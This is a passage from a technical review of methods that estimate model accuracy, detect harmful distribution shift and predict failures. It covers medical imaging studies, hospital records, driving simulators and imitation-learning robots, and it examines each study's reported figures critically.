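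A separate check for unfamiliar inputs flagged all five as low-confidence, but this is weak evidence that it can identify wrong predictions. The check compares a request with the range of the training data on seven characteristics, and the researchers chose the five cases because they lay outside that range, so the check had to flag them. A real test would include unusual requests that the system predicts well and ordinary ones that it predicts badly. Balamurugan and Bush say that five cases illustrate a kind of failure and can't provide an error rate.

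Their results on more ordinary requests are less favourable to the confidence labels. Out of 261 predictions, the 201 with high confidence had an average error of 18%, the 52 with medium confidence 146%, and the 8 with low confidence 39%. The system withholds only the low-confidence group, although the medium group had the largest average error. This leaves the average error of the remaining predictions at about 44%, the same as before. Withholding the medium group as well would reduce it to 18%, but 23% of all predictions would then be withheld. Eight cases are too few to conclude much about the low-confidence group, and averages of percentage errors can depend on a few extreme values.

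The second study is about nuclear fusion. In a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, a vertically stretched plasma can drift up or down and hit the wall. Controllers need to know how fast this instability grows. At a growth rate of 100 per second, the displacement grows by a factor of about 2.7 every hundredth of a second. A detailed physics program takes about three minutes to calculate the rate. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster substitute, a neural network that was trained to imitate the program and takes 35 milliseconds. The data came from experiments on one tokamak, Alcator C-Mod, and simulations of another, SPARC.

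The measure of uncertainty was the standard deviation of the predictions from an ensemble of five networks. When the test cases were split into four equal groups by this standard deviation, the average error rose steadily from 3.1 per second in the lowest group to 18.3 per second in the highest.

This is a good result for an uncertainty score, though part of it may come from the wide range of growth rates. Rates in the SPARC data run from 10 to 1,200 per second, and both the error and the disagreement could be larger when the rate is high. Measuring errors relative to the true rate would help separate these effects. The task also suits an ensemble unusually well. The physics program always returns the same answer for the same input, so the labels contain no random noise and nearly all of the error comes from lack of knowledge.

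The ensemble's networks also disagreed more on a machine missing from their training data. When Kumar and colleagues trained them only on C-Mod data and tested them on comparable SPARC cases, the average error was 18.7 per second, compared with 8.1 after training on both machines. Average disagreement rose from 7.6 to 24.3 per second, and the share of cases flagged as unfamiliar rose from 12% to 67%, which still left a third of the SPARC cases unflagged.

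The intervals around the predictions were less reliable on more extreme plasmas. Nominal 90% intervals contained the reference value in 89.2% of C-Mod cases and 86.8% of SPARC cases, but in only 81.4% of the SPARC cases with the most extreme shapes or pressures.

Kumar and colleagues note that their reference answers come from the physics program, so the errors measure how well the network imitates that program, not how well it predicts a real plasma in a working reactor. They also say that, before anyone deploys the score, researchers would need to measure how many dangerous cases it catches when it refers a given share of predictions to a slower method. The average error for each quarter of the cases doesn't provide that number, because the five networks could still agree on a few predictions with large errors.

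## Detecting lost accuracy across many cases without labels

A hospital may wait weeks or months to learn whether a model's answers were right, and labels from doctors are expensive. In the meantime, its staff can estimate the model's overall accuracy on last month's cases. This is a different task from failure detection, and a score that works well for one can be useless for the other.

If a calibrated model reports a confidence of 0.8 on every input, its scores can't help find errors, but they can be used to estimate accuracy. About 800 of every 1,000 answers should be right, and the true number will rarely differ from that by more than 25. Another model might give every wrong answer a worse score than every right one. Its scores would be perfect for failure detection, but you couldn't tell from them whether 5% or 30% of the answers were wrong without knowing where in the ranking the errors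 began.

Errors in judging single cases partly cancel out over a large batch, but systematic errors do not. If a shift makes a model wrong more often without lowering its confidence, a larger batch makes the accuracy estimate more stable but does not correct it.

### Alarms for harmless shifts

Many monitors test whether a new batch of inputs has the same distribution as an old one, instead of estimating accuracy. A common test is *maximum mean discrepancy*, which transforms each input's features, averages them over each batch and measures the distance between the two averages. To check whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, the monitor pools the two batches and splits the pool at random, for example 999 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the monitor raises an alarm.

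An alarm for distribution shift is correct whenever the inputs have changed, but many changes are harmless. Suppose 20 of 100 batches contain a shift, and 5 of those shifts lower accuracy. A monitor that detects every shift and raises a false alarm for 5% of the unchanged batches will raise 24 alarms. In 19 of those cases, accuracy has not fallen. Larger batches can make the problem worse because they let the test detect smaller differences.

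In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by constructing shifts that have no effect on a model's output. They used two published networks that look for diseases in chest X-rays. Each network calculates 1,024 features per image, and its last layer combines them into the outputs. Some changes to the features cancel out in this layer. If an output is 2a + b, for example, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 2 leaves it the same. The researchers made changes like this to the features of 2,000 images, and every output stayed the same to 13 decimal places. A monitor that tested the features raised an alarm in all six versions of the experiment, but one that tested the output logits for five diseases never did.

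They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and lower contrast. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the logit monitor in 52%, compared with 3% to 7% for either monitor on unaltered images. In a typical condition, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that had no effect on the five logits.

Badea and colleagues measured harm as the rise in the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a disease and the truth (1 if present, 0 if not). To test how well each signal tracks harm, they fitted a formula that predicts harm from that signal, using nine types of image change on one network, then applied it to the tenth type on the other network. The shift in the average predicted probabilities gave the most accurate predictions, with an average error of 0.0068, compared with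 0.0148 for a baseline that always predicted the average harm. The feature signals did no better than the baseline.

The ranking changed when harm was measured as a loss of AUROC. The feature test then had the lowest error, 43% below the baseline, while the error of the average probabilities was 63% above it. The probabilities may also have predicted the Brier score well partly because the Brier score is calculated from them.

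A feature monitor can also miss changes that worsen a network's predictions. In a follow-up with two newer networks, the researchers altered the features just enough to add a constant to the logits. The two larger constants worsened the Brier score in both networks and always set off the logit monitor, but never the feature monitor. The two networks in the main experiment had fallen short of the minimum AUROC of 0.75 that the study had set. The newer networks exceeded it, and the shifts that left the outputs unchanged again set off only the feature monitor.

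### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of a batch's accuracy is *average confidence*, the highest probability the model assigns to any class, averaged over all the cases. This estimate is usually too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Two other methods use labelled examples from familiar data to correct for this. *Difference of confidences* measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy on those examples, then subtracts it from the batch's average confidence. *Average thresholded confidence*, the method from Garg and colleagues, uses the examples to set a confidence threshold and estimates accuracy as the share of cases in the batch that exceed it.

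Suppose a model is right on 7 of 10 labelled familiar cases, and its confidences on them are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. On ten new cases, they are 0.98, 0.93, 0.90, 0.82, 0.71, 0.64, 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. The three methods give very different estimates of accuracy on the new cases:

- *Average confidence* is 72%.
- *Difference of confidences* gives 60%. On the familiar cases, average confidence was 82% and accuracy 70%, so the method subtracts 12 points from 72%.
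- *Average thresholded confidence* gives 40%. A threshold of 0.75 puts 7 of the 10 familiar cases above it, which matches the accuracy of 70%. Only 4 of the 10 new cases are above 0.75.

The last method estimates only the total number of right answers, so its estimate still holds if one of those four answers is wrong and one of the other six is right. It also reacts more strongly than average confidence in this example, where the share of cases above the threshold fell by 30 points between the two batches and average confidence fell by 10. This stronger reaction helps when accuracy falls faster than confidence, but it could also make the estimate too pessimistic.

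Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on three image classification tasks and introduced their own method, MOVAL, in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Two tasks used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with training sets in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They tested these models on 95 artificial corruptions each. The third task was to classify skin lesions, with training images from one collection and test images from seven others. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

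| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 11.7 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 5.0 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| MOVAL | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Uncorrected average confidence was practically useless. All the methods that use confidence also assume that its relationship to accuracy stays roughly the same after the shift. The impossibility result from Garg and colleagues implies that no method can confirm this assumption from inputs alone.

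### MOVAL: calibration class by class

MOVAL changes the existing methods in two ways. It calibrates each predicted class separately, and it combines several measures of confidence.

Calibrating each class separately matters because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Suppose a model labels 900 lesions "benign", with 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy, and another 100 "melanoma", with 60% average confidence and 80% accuracy. Overall, confidence is 91.5% and accuracy is 89%, so difference of confidences subtracts 2.5 points from the confidence of every case. Now suppose half the predictions in a new batch are "melanoma", and each label has the same average confidence and accuracy as before. The true accuracy is 85%, but the single correction gives 75%. Correcting the two classes separately, by −5 and +20 points, gives 85%.

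This also makes it possible to estimate measures other than accuracy, such as *sensitivity*, the share of real cases of a disease that the model detects, and *precision*, the share of its positive predictions that are right. Hospitals often care more about these measures because, when nearly all patients are healthy, a model can reach high accuracy by calling everyone healthy.

MOVAL draws on four measures of confidence: the highest probability, entropy, a score based on the squares of the probabilities, and *energy*, which uses the logits directly. The full version averages the results from three combinations of confidence measure and calibration method. Some of MOVAL's improvement comes from the choice of measure. On skin lesions, average thresholded confidence had an error of 8.3 points with the highest probability but 4.9 with energy, even without separate calibration for each class.

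Li and colleagues evaluated MOVAL in 6,572 test settings across the three classification tasks and three *segmentation* tasks, in which a network outlines the heart, the prostate or damage from a stroke in MRI scans. Compared with the best existing method, MOVAL reduced the average error in estimating classification accuracy from 4.86 to 3.09 points, or 36%. The reduction was 43% for skin lesions and almost zero for CIFAR-100. For segmentation, the methods estimated the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average error fell from 7.1 to 3.4 points for the heart scans and from 16.1 to 7.7 for the other two segmentation tasks.

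These figures can be compared with the error from labelling a random sample of cases. If the true accuracy is near 80%, checking about 70 random cases gives an average error of 3.9 points, the same as MOVAL's error on skin lesions. Checking about 20 gives an average error of 6.9 points, the same as the best existing method's. MOVAL therefore saves labelling work where labels are scarce, but anyone who can label a few hundred random cases will get a better estimate without assuming anything about the shift.

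MOVAL's estimates of precision were much worse. In the classification tasks they were off by 24 points on average, compared with 27 for the best existing method. If half of the predictions for a class are right, estimating precision by checking just three of them would give a similar error. Li and colleagues explain that only positive predictions can be used to calibrate precision, and they advise against relying on MOVAL alone where precision matters most, such as when a false positive leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

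Accuracy estimates were also poor when the class frequencies changed a lot. When the CIFAR-10 test images came only from the two rarest classes, calibrating each class separately reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful. This method also requires enough labelled examples of each class, about 60 for the most stable results.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for *acquisition shifts*, changes in how images are made, such as a new scanner or a different protocol. They advise users to make sure doctors apply the same labelling standards as before and the patients come from a similar population. For more severe shifts, they recommend checking a small labelled sample. They also treat strong disagreement between the confidence measures as a warning that the shift may be more than an acquisition shift.

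The evidence is narrower than the number of test settings suggests. Of the 197 shifts in the classification tasks, 190 were artificial corruptions of the same two sets of photographs, and only seven were real changes of source. The combination of confidence measure and calibration method also varied between tasks, so someone with a new task would have to choose a combination without knowing which works best there.

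### D3M: an alarm based on disagreement

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a monitor called D3M that raises an alarm instead of estimating accuracy. They designed it to ignore harmless shifts. It works in three steps:

1. *Train.* The researchers give the network a Bayesian last layer, which produces a bell curve of possible values for each logit instead of a single number. The curve is wider where the layer is less sure. The model's official answer is the class with the highest probability after averaging over the curves.
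2. *Calibrate.* They take a batch of familiar inputs that the network did not see in training and draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers from the curves. For each set, they calculate the share of answers that differ from the official ones, and they record only the highest share. They repeat this for 1,000 batches.
3. *Deploy.* They calculate the highest disagreement rate for a batch of new inputs in the same way. If it reaches the 90th percentile of the familiar rates, D3M raises an alarm.

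The threshold should produce a false alarm for about one familiar batch in ten. The 5,000 draws replace the critic in Rosenfeld and Garg's method and take less computation, since the critic has to be trained to disagree with the model. Once in use, D3M needs neither further training nor the original training data. This helps in hospitals, where privacy rules may forbid keeping patients' records for this purpose.

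The formulas show that D3M is closely related to average confidence. With the setting used on every dataset except Camelyon17, the probability that a drawn answer differs from the official one is exactly one minus the model's confidence. The average disagreement rate is therefore one minus the average confidence, and the highest of 5,000 rates is an extreme draw around that average. Suppose a batch contains 20 cases, each with a confidence of 0.9 and drawn independently. A set of drawn answers differs from the official ones on 2 cases on average, and the most extreme of 5,000 sets differs on about 8. If the confidence falls to 0.8, these figures rise to 4 and to 11 or 12. D3M should therefore miss harmful shifts that leave confidence unchanged, as confidence-based estimates do.

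Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets with shifts known to lower accuracy. They trained the heart disease model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 new photographs that closely resemble those in CIFAR-10, but many models do slightly worse on them. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes, some with cancer, from several hospitals. The table gives the true positive rate, the share of shifted batches that set off the alarm. Detectron is an earlier monitor that also measures disagreement, but it needs the training data and further training during use.

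| Cases per batch | Heart disease: D3M | Heart disease: Detectron | CIFAR-10.1: D3M | CIFAR-10.1: Detectron | Camelyon17: D3M | Camelyon17: Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 24% | 40% | 37% | 89% | 97% |
| 20 | 25% | 57% | 45% | 54% | 93% | 100% |
| 50 | 69% | 82% | 74% | 83% | 99% | 96% |
| 100 | 93% | – | 91% | – | 100% | – |
| 200 | 99% | – | 99% | – | 100% | – |

D3M detected nearly every shifted batch of 200 cases but was unreliable with 50 or fewer, except on Camelyon17. Its results also varied widely between training runs. For heart disease, the detection rate for batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

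A distance score can miss a harmful shift, as it did on CIFAR-10.1. A test based on a version of Mahalanobis distance raised an alarm for at most 5% of the batches, fewer than the 10% expected by chance. A test based on an ensemble's uncertainty raised an alarm for 33% of batches of 10, 52% of batches of 20 and 68% of batches of 50. The new photographs look like the old ones, so their distance scores differ little, but the models' predictions are apparently less certain on the new ones.

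These detection rates are probably higher than a user would achieve. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the training until they had ten runs in which fewer than 10% of familiar batches raised a false alarm, and they counted only those runs. They therefore required the low false positive rate rather than finding it. A hospital could apply the same check before using the monitor. But the researchers also chose the D3M settings that best detected the harmful shifts, and a hospital couldn't do that because it doesn't know in advance which shift will occur.

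The paper also offers mathematical guarantees, but only for an idealized D3M that distinguishes two classes. This version searches every model of a given kind that is about as accurate as the one in use, instead of drawing alternatives at random. The proofs assume that the correct label for any input stays the same, which excludes concept shift. A shift is "deteriorating" if at least one of the searched models disagrees with the model in use more often on new inputs than on familiar ones. If none does and there is enough training data, the false positive rate stays close to the chosen level.

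This doesn't rule out alarms when accuracy is unchanged, since a shift could increase disagreement without increasing errors. To exclude that case, the paper requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error rate on familiar data and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs. But disagreement between two models is such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ. The condition therefore can't hold for a real shift, and the proof doesn't establish that more disagreement means lower accuracy.

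Detection can also fail when the model in use is not very accurate, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. Many different models are then equally good on familiar data, and some of them already disagree with the model in use a great deal there. Their highest disagreement with it on new inputs may be no higher, even though the shift is harmful. A larger batch doesn't help in that case, but a more accurate model might.

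### Hospital records

Benchmarks in which every shift is harmful can't show whether a monitor ignores harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also used the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. They trained a model on admissions up to mid-2017 and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other monitors. The threshold allowed false alarms for 5% of familiar batches of 200 patients.

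The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with an increasing share of patients over 85. Performance fell clearly when the share was large, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best other method. The shift was easy to detect because the two groups differ greatly, with 0.8% of the younger patients dying within 14 days compared with 7.8% of the older ones. All the monitors detected it, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether D3M can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. The half-years in which D3M raised no alarm are better evidence of that, although a monitor that rarely detects anything would also have raised none.

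In the study by Subasri and colleagues, the alarm about BNP and D-dimer tests coincided with worse performance, but a monitor can also detect drift when performance is nearly unchanged. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken between 2016 and 2020. A network classified the X-rays for 14 findings. A monitor compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, using maximum mean discrepancy on a combination of image features and the network's outputs. The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay, but the network's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

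The pandemic may still have harmed the model. AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients, so it can stay the same while the probabilities become badly calibrated. An average over 14 findings can also hide a change in one of them. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings varied more. The labels used to measure accuracy came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and the researchers point out that drift can affect such programs too. If the reports changed in style or content during the pandemic, the measured accuracy could be too high or too low.

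Kore and colleagues also found that the monitor's sensitivity depended heavily on which patients became more common. With batches of 4,000 images, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 the increase had to reach 30%. They could not explain the difference, and they warn that such a monitor may protect some groups of patients better than others.

Batch size also mattered. When the researchers raised the share of men, the monitor detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images but did not detect any increase with 500. A large radiology provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays in a few days, but a small one may need months, and the model could misread many images in that time.

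All of these studies applied their monitors to past data, so they can't show how staff would respond to an alarm or how many alarms they would tolerate before ignoring them. Live monitoring also means repeated testing, and Kore and colleagues made no correction for the number of tests. If a hospital ran 60 independent monthly tests at the 5% level, it would get three false alarms in five years on average, even if nothing changed. Real-time monitors do exist in radiology, and Badea and colleagues mention one for a model that detects bleeding in the brain.

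Kore and colleagues recommend using a drift alarm to decide when to pay for new labels and which cases to label. They don't claim that drift means lost accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and 90% of patients are men. Its overall error rate is 9.2%. If women become 90% of patients, the rate rises to 18.8%. But a hospital that still checks 90 men and 10 women every month will keep measuring about 9.2%. A drift alarm would signal that the sample needs to change.

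## Driving simulators and robots, where failures can be observed

In most of the tests described so far, a model's output had no effect on its next input. When Wang and colleagues measured steering errors, for example, the network received the next recorded image however badly it had steered on the last one. In a *closed-loop* test, the system acts on its outputs, and those actions affect its next input. A car travelling at 30 mph and pointing one degree away from its lane moves sideways by about 23 cm every second. The network can correct the error by steering back, but if the error lasts four seconds, the car moves almost a metre sideways and may leave the road.

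*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) points out that nobody knows the correct steering angle for a new scene, and that a good driver might take the same bend at different angles depending on speed. It therefore counts a failure only when the car hits something or leaves the road. These events happen at a definite time, so researchers can check whether a score gave a warning early enough to be useful.

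### SelfOracle

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues built a monitor called SelfOracle, which uses an *autoencoder* to measure how unfamiliar a camera image is. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction. The team trained the autoencoder only on images from sunny drives, so it should reconstruct a snowy road badly. Unlike the distance scores described earlier, this score uses nothing from inside the steering network, although both networks were trained on the same images.

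To set the threshold, the researchers fit a curve (a gamma distribution) to the errors from normal driving and find the value that errors should exceed only 5% or 1% of the time under that curve. SelfOracle also averages the error over several recent images, so one odd image doesn't set off an alarm.

They tested it in the Udacity driving simulator with three steering networks on three tracks. Darkness, rain, snow and fog came and went in 60-second cycles, sometimes in combination. An alarm counted as a warning only if it fell in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

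With the 5% threshold, the best version of SelfOracle caught 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows in normal driving and 11.9% of failure-free windows in the altered conditions. With the 1% threshold, the false alarm rates fell to 0.2% and 5.2%, but SelfOracle caught only 56% of the failures. (The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, which doesn't match its table.)

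An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so in good weather a rate of 4.6% would mean about 55 false alarms per hour, and a rate of 0.2% would mean two or three. In the altered conditions, 72% of the alarms at the 5% threshold were not followed by a failure.

The choice of threshold mattered as much as the score. Another version of SelfOracle, which predicts each image from the previous ones, was about as good at ranking dangerous windows above safe ones. But the 5% threshold was far too high for it, so it raised no false alarms in normal driving and caught only 10% of failures. The researchers also tested a nearest-neighbour distance that uses the features of a general image classifier. It was based on an earlier tool, DeepRoad, which they reimplemented because the original code was unavailable. This method caught 33% of failures, with false alarms in 9.7% of failure-free windows in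 the altered conditions.

The abstract reports that SelfOracle gave warnings up to six seconds ahead. Its performance hardly fell when the researchers required earlier warnings, which surprised them, and they urge caution about this result. The weather in the simulator worsened gradually by design, so SelfOracle may have detected bad weather instead of an approaching failure. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever it rains will give a warning before every crash in the rain, however early the warning has to be.

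### Disagreement between steering networks

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tests uncertainty scores in the same simulator. The scores measure how much the predicted steering angle varies between dropout runs of one network or between the members of an ensemble. Some of the study's 265 failures happened in extreme weather or darkness, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and the rest in sunshine with *mutants*, deliberately faulty versions of the steering network. The weather in the mutants' drives is familiar, so a monitor that detects only unfamiliar weather should miss these failures.

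The researchers checked for an alarm one, two and three seconds before each failure. They also re-tested SelfOracle and ThirdEye, a monitor that uses maps of the image regions that influence the steering. The table gives the share of failures each method caught, averaged over the three time points. It also gives precision, the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over all three groups.

| Method | Extreme conditions | Milder weather | Mutants in sunshine | Precision |
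|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 89% | 92% | 78% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |

SelfOracle did worst on the mutants, as expected, because its score only measures how familiar the images are. It still caught 82% of their failures one second ahead, but only 41% three seconds ahead. The car's own errors may explain this drop. As a car drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera records the road from an unusual angle, so the images become unfamiliar even in sunshine. In a closed loop, bad driving can therefore cause distribution shift as well as result from it, and a monitor that relies on detecting the shift may react late.

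The ensembles were the best predictors, but they also became less reliable further ahead. The ensemble of 50 predicted every failure one second ahead and 84% three seconds ahead. In milder weather, it missed 30% of failures at three seconds. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in which three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. At that speed, the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds, but only 13 metres in one second.

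The table only partly supports the abstract's claim that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks. In extreme conditions, more than half the alarms from the ensembles of 5 and 10 networks were false, while the ensemble of 50 raised no false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that 50 networks may be impractical in a car, although on their computer the ensemble took only 17.7 milliseconds per image.

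It's also unclear under which conditions the false alarms occurred. According to one passage, the researchers counted them in normal driving, but according to another, they measured precision in abnormal conditions. Readers therefore can't convert the figures into false alarms per hour. The precision is probably too high, because the researchers used the same failures to choose the best settings and threshold for each method.

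The two studies give very different results for SelfOracle. In the original study, it caught 55% of the failures of DAVE-2, one of the three steering networks, at the 1% threshold. In the re-test, it caught 95% of DAVE-2's failures in extreme conditions at the same threshold. The re-test required less advance notice and calculated the windows differently, so the share of failures caught is hard to interpret without the rules for counting a warning. The re-test was also not independent, because two of its three authors had helped develop SelfOracle.

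Both studies ran the monitors on recorded drives. The car drove in a closed loop, but the monitor was outside it, so an alarm never made the car brake or hand over control. The results can show that an alarm came before a crash, but not that acting on it would have prevented the crash.

For the ensembles, Grewal and colleagues took the recordings from an earlier study and trained new networks to calculate uncertainty, so the networks that became uncertain were apparently not the ones steering. If so, the good results on mutants show that a healthy network's uncertainty can rise when a faulty one goes off course, but not that the faulty network's own uncertainty rises.

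### Robots that fold, stack and push

Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations. The robot's control model, or *policy*, takes camera images and generates a short sequence of movements, partly at random, so the same image can lead to different movements. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor for such robots that combines an OOD score with an uncertainty score.

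The OOD score uses *random network distillation*. The researchers take a network with random weights and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on image features from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs. This distance tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs because the second network was trained only on familiar ones.

To score uncertainty, FIPER generates between 30 and 256 movement sequences from the same observation. It divides the space around the robot into cells, counts how many sequences put the robot's hand in each cell at each step, and adds up the entropies of the resulting distributions. Entropy is better than variance here because several different movements may all be good. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. If half the sequences lead to −1 and half to +1, the robot has two clear plans, the variance is 1, and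 the entropy is 1 bit. If the sequences spread evenly over eight cells between −1 and +1, the robot has no clear plan. The variance then falls to about 0.33, but the entropy rises to 3 bits.

FIPER scores how unfamiliar the scene is and how uncertain the policy's movements are. It adds up each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds, because the policy may be able to handle an unfamiliar scene, and its movements can be briefly uncertain even in a successful run.

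Römer and colleagues set the thresholds with successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They tried three types:

- A *constant* threshold is a high percentile of the highest scores from each run.
- A *conformal band* changes over the course of the run.
- A simpler *time-varying* threshold treats each moment separately.

For the constant threshold and the band, conformal prediction limits the probability of a false alarm during a new successful run, provided the run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The time-varying threshold has no such guarantee, but FIPER's main results use it because it gave the best balance between accuracy and early warning.

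The guarantee is weak with only 10 runs. A new run of the same kind has a one in eleven chance of scoring higher than all of them, so no finite constant threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate below about 9%. The researchers also used the same runs to train the OOD score and to set the thresholds, though they note that the proof strictly requires separate data.

In the three simulated tasks, a robot sorted blocks into boxes, stacked blocks or pushed a T-shaped object into position. In the two real tasks, a robot arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. To cause failures, the researchers changed the sizes, positions or starting angles of the objects. Even in familiar conditions, the robot failed in 40% of stacking runs and 60% of the runs with the T-shaped object.

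The table gives averages over the five tasks, with 1,500 simulated test runs and 40 real ones. It shows the alarm time as a share of the maximum run length, only for failures that FIPER caught.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD score alone | 89% | 55% | 18% |
| Uncertainty alone | 92% | 44% | 25% |
| Both, time-varying threshold | 92% | 35% | 30% |
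| Both, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either, time-varying threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

On average, requiring both scores reduced false alarms without increasing missed failures. But nearly all of the gain over uncertainty alone came from the real tasks, which had 20 test runs each. In the simulated tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy over failed and successful runs was at most one percentage point higher than that of uncertainty alone. In the chair task, balanced accuracy was 96%, compared with 80% for uncertainty alone, because the share of successful runs with a false alarm fell from 40% to 7%, a difference of only four or five runs.

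The conformal band's false alarm rate of 16%, averaged over target rates from 1% to 10%, is also higher than intended. The researchers explain that the guarantee applies only to familiar conditions, while most of their tests involved changed ones.

*Foresight* (2026) uses a *world model*, a network that has learned how scenes change, to predict the consequences of a robot's actions. It trains its detector on runs labelled as successes or failures, and its limit on false alarms also depends on the calibration runs matching the conditions of use. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately altered examples can make a detector more robust when the calibration runs don't match those conditions.

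### Early, late and unnecessary alarms

FIPER's alarm times are hard to compare with those in the driving studies because Römer and colleagues report neither when the decisive mistake happened nor the warning time in seconds. FIPER raised the alarm after 30% of the maximum time on average, and around step 23 of 70 for the pretzel. But a run counts as a failure if the robot hasn't finished the task by the end, and the decisive mistake may have happened much earlier. If a block falls off the table at step 20 and the alarm comes at step 25, the alarm is early by this measure but too late to save the block.

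The length of a run can also make a monitor look better than it is. Successful runs usually finish sooner, so a score that accumulates from the start is higher in failed runs only because they last longer. Römer and colleagues found that accumulating scores could improve accuracy, but the alarms came much later, so FIPER uses only recent steps.

Some failures are impossible to predict from the start. When the researchers twisted the rope around its own axis, it looked normal in the first images and sprang back towards its old shape only after the robot had put one end down. FIPER gave no warning at all for 25% of failures in sorting and 16% in stacking. It missed none in the real tasks, but those had fewer than 20 failures in total.

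False alarm rates per window are not directly comparable with rates per run. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each window, and the windows are independent, a run of 20 windows has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. SelfOracle's false alarm rate of 11.9% per window is therefore less favourable than it looks next to FIPER's 35% per run.

An alarm may be useful even if no failure follows. The car may have come within centimetres of the edge before recovering, and all three studies would count that alarm as false. Some evidence suggests that near misses are informative. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, search for near misses in CARLA, another driving simulator, and make small changes to each situation. This exposed 38% more failures than a search guided by an existing failure predictor. Their method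 is for testing cars before use, not for warning them on the road, but recording near misses would also help to separate useful alarms from pointless ones.

### From the simulator to the road

A driving system can pass a lane-keeping test in one simulator and fail it in another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) addresses this problem by running tests in several simulators and looking for failures that don't depend on which one is used. SelfOracle and the ensembles of steering networks were tested only in Udacity's simulator, so some of the failures they predicted may be specific to it.

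In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a simulator with a physical car one-sixteenth of normal size by testing three steering networks in both. The physical car drove on a closed track without traffic, and the simulator contained a detailed copy of the car. The physical car couldn't measure its own position on the road, so they trained another network to estimate it from the camera images.

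The predicted steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the physical car, but the car's path and the networks' uncertainty differed. Part of the difference in uncertainty could be because the researchers used 64 dropout runs in the simulator and only 16 on the physical car. Still, a threshold that produces few false alarms in a simulator may produce many more, or miss more failures, on a real car.

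Corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures in the physical car than in the simulator, so simulated tests alone would have underestimated the danger. But the physical car withstood adversarial attacks better than the simulated car did.

Uncertainty could nevertheless halve the number of physical tests if each test was run in the simulator first and the network's uncertainty there was used to decide whether to repeat it on the physical car. Uncertainty in a simulator can therefore help identify which conditions are dangerous for a small real car. The comparison didn't test whether uncertainty can warn a moving car a few seconds before it leaves the road, which is a harder task.

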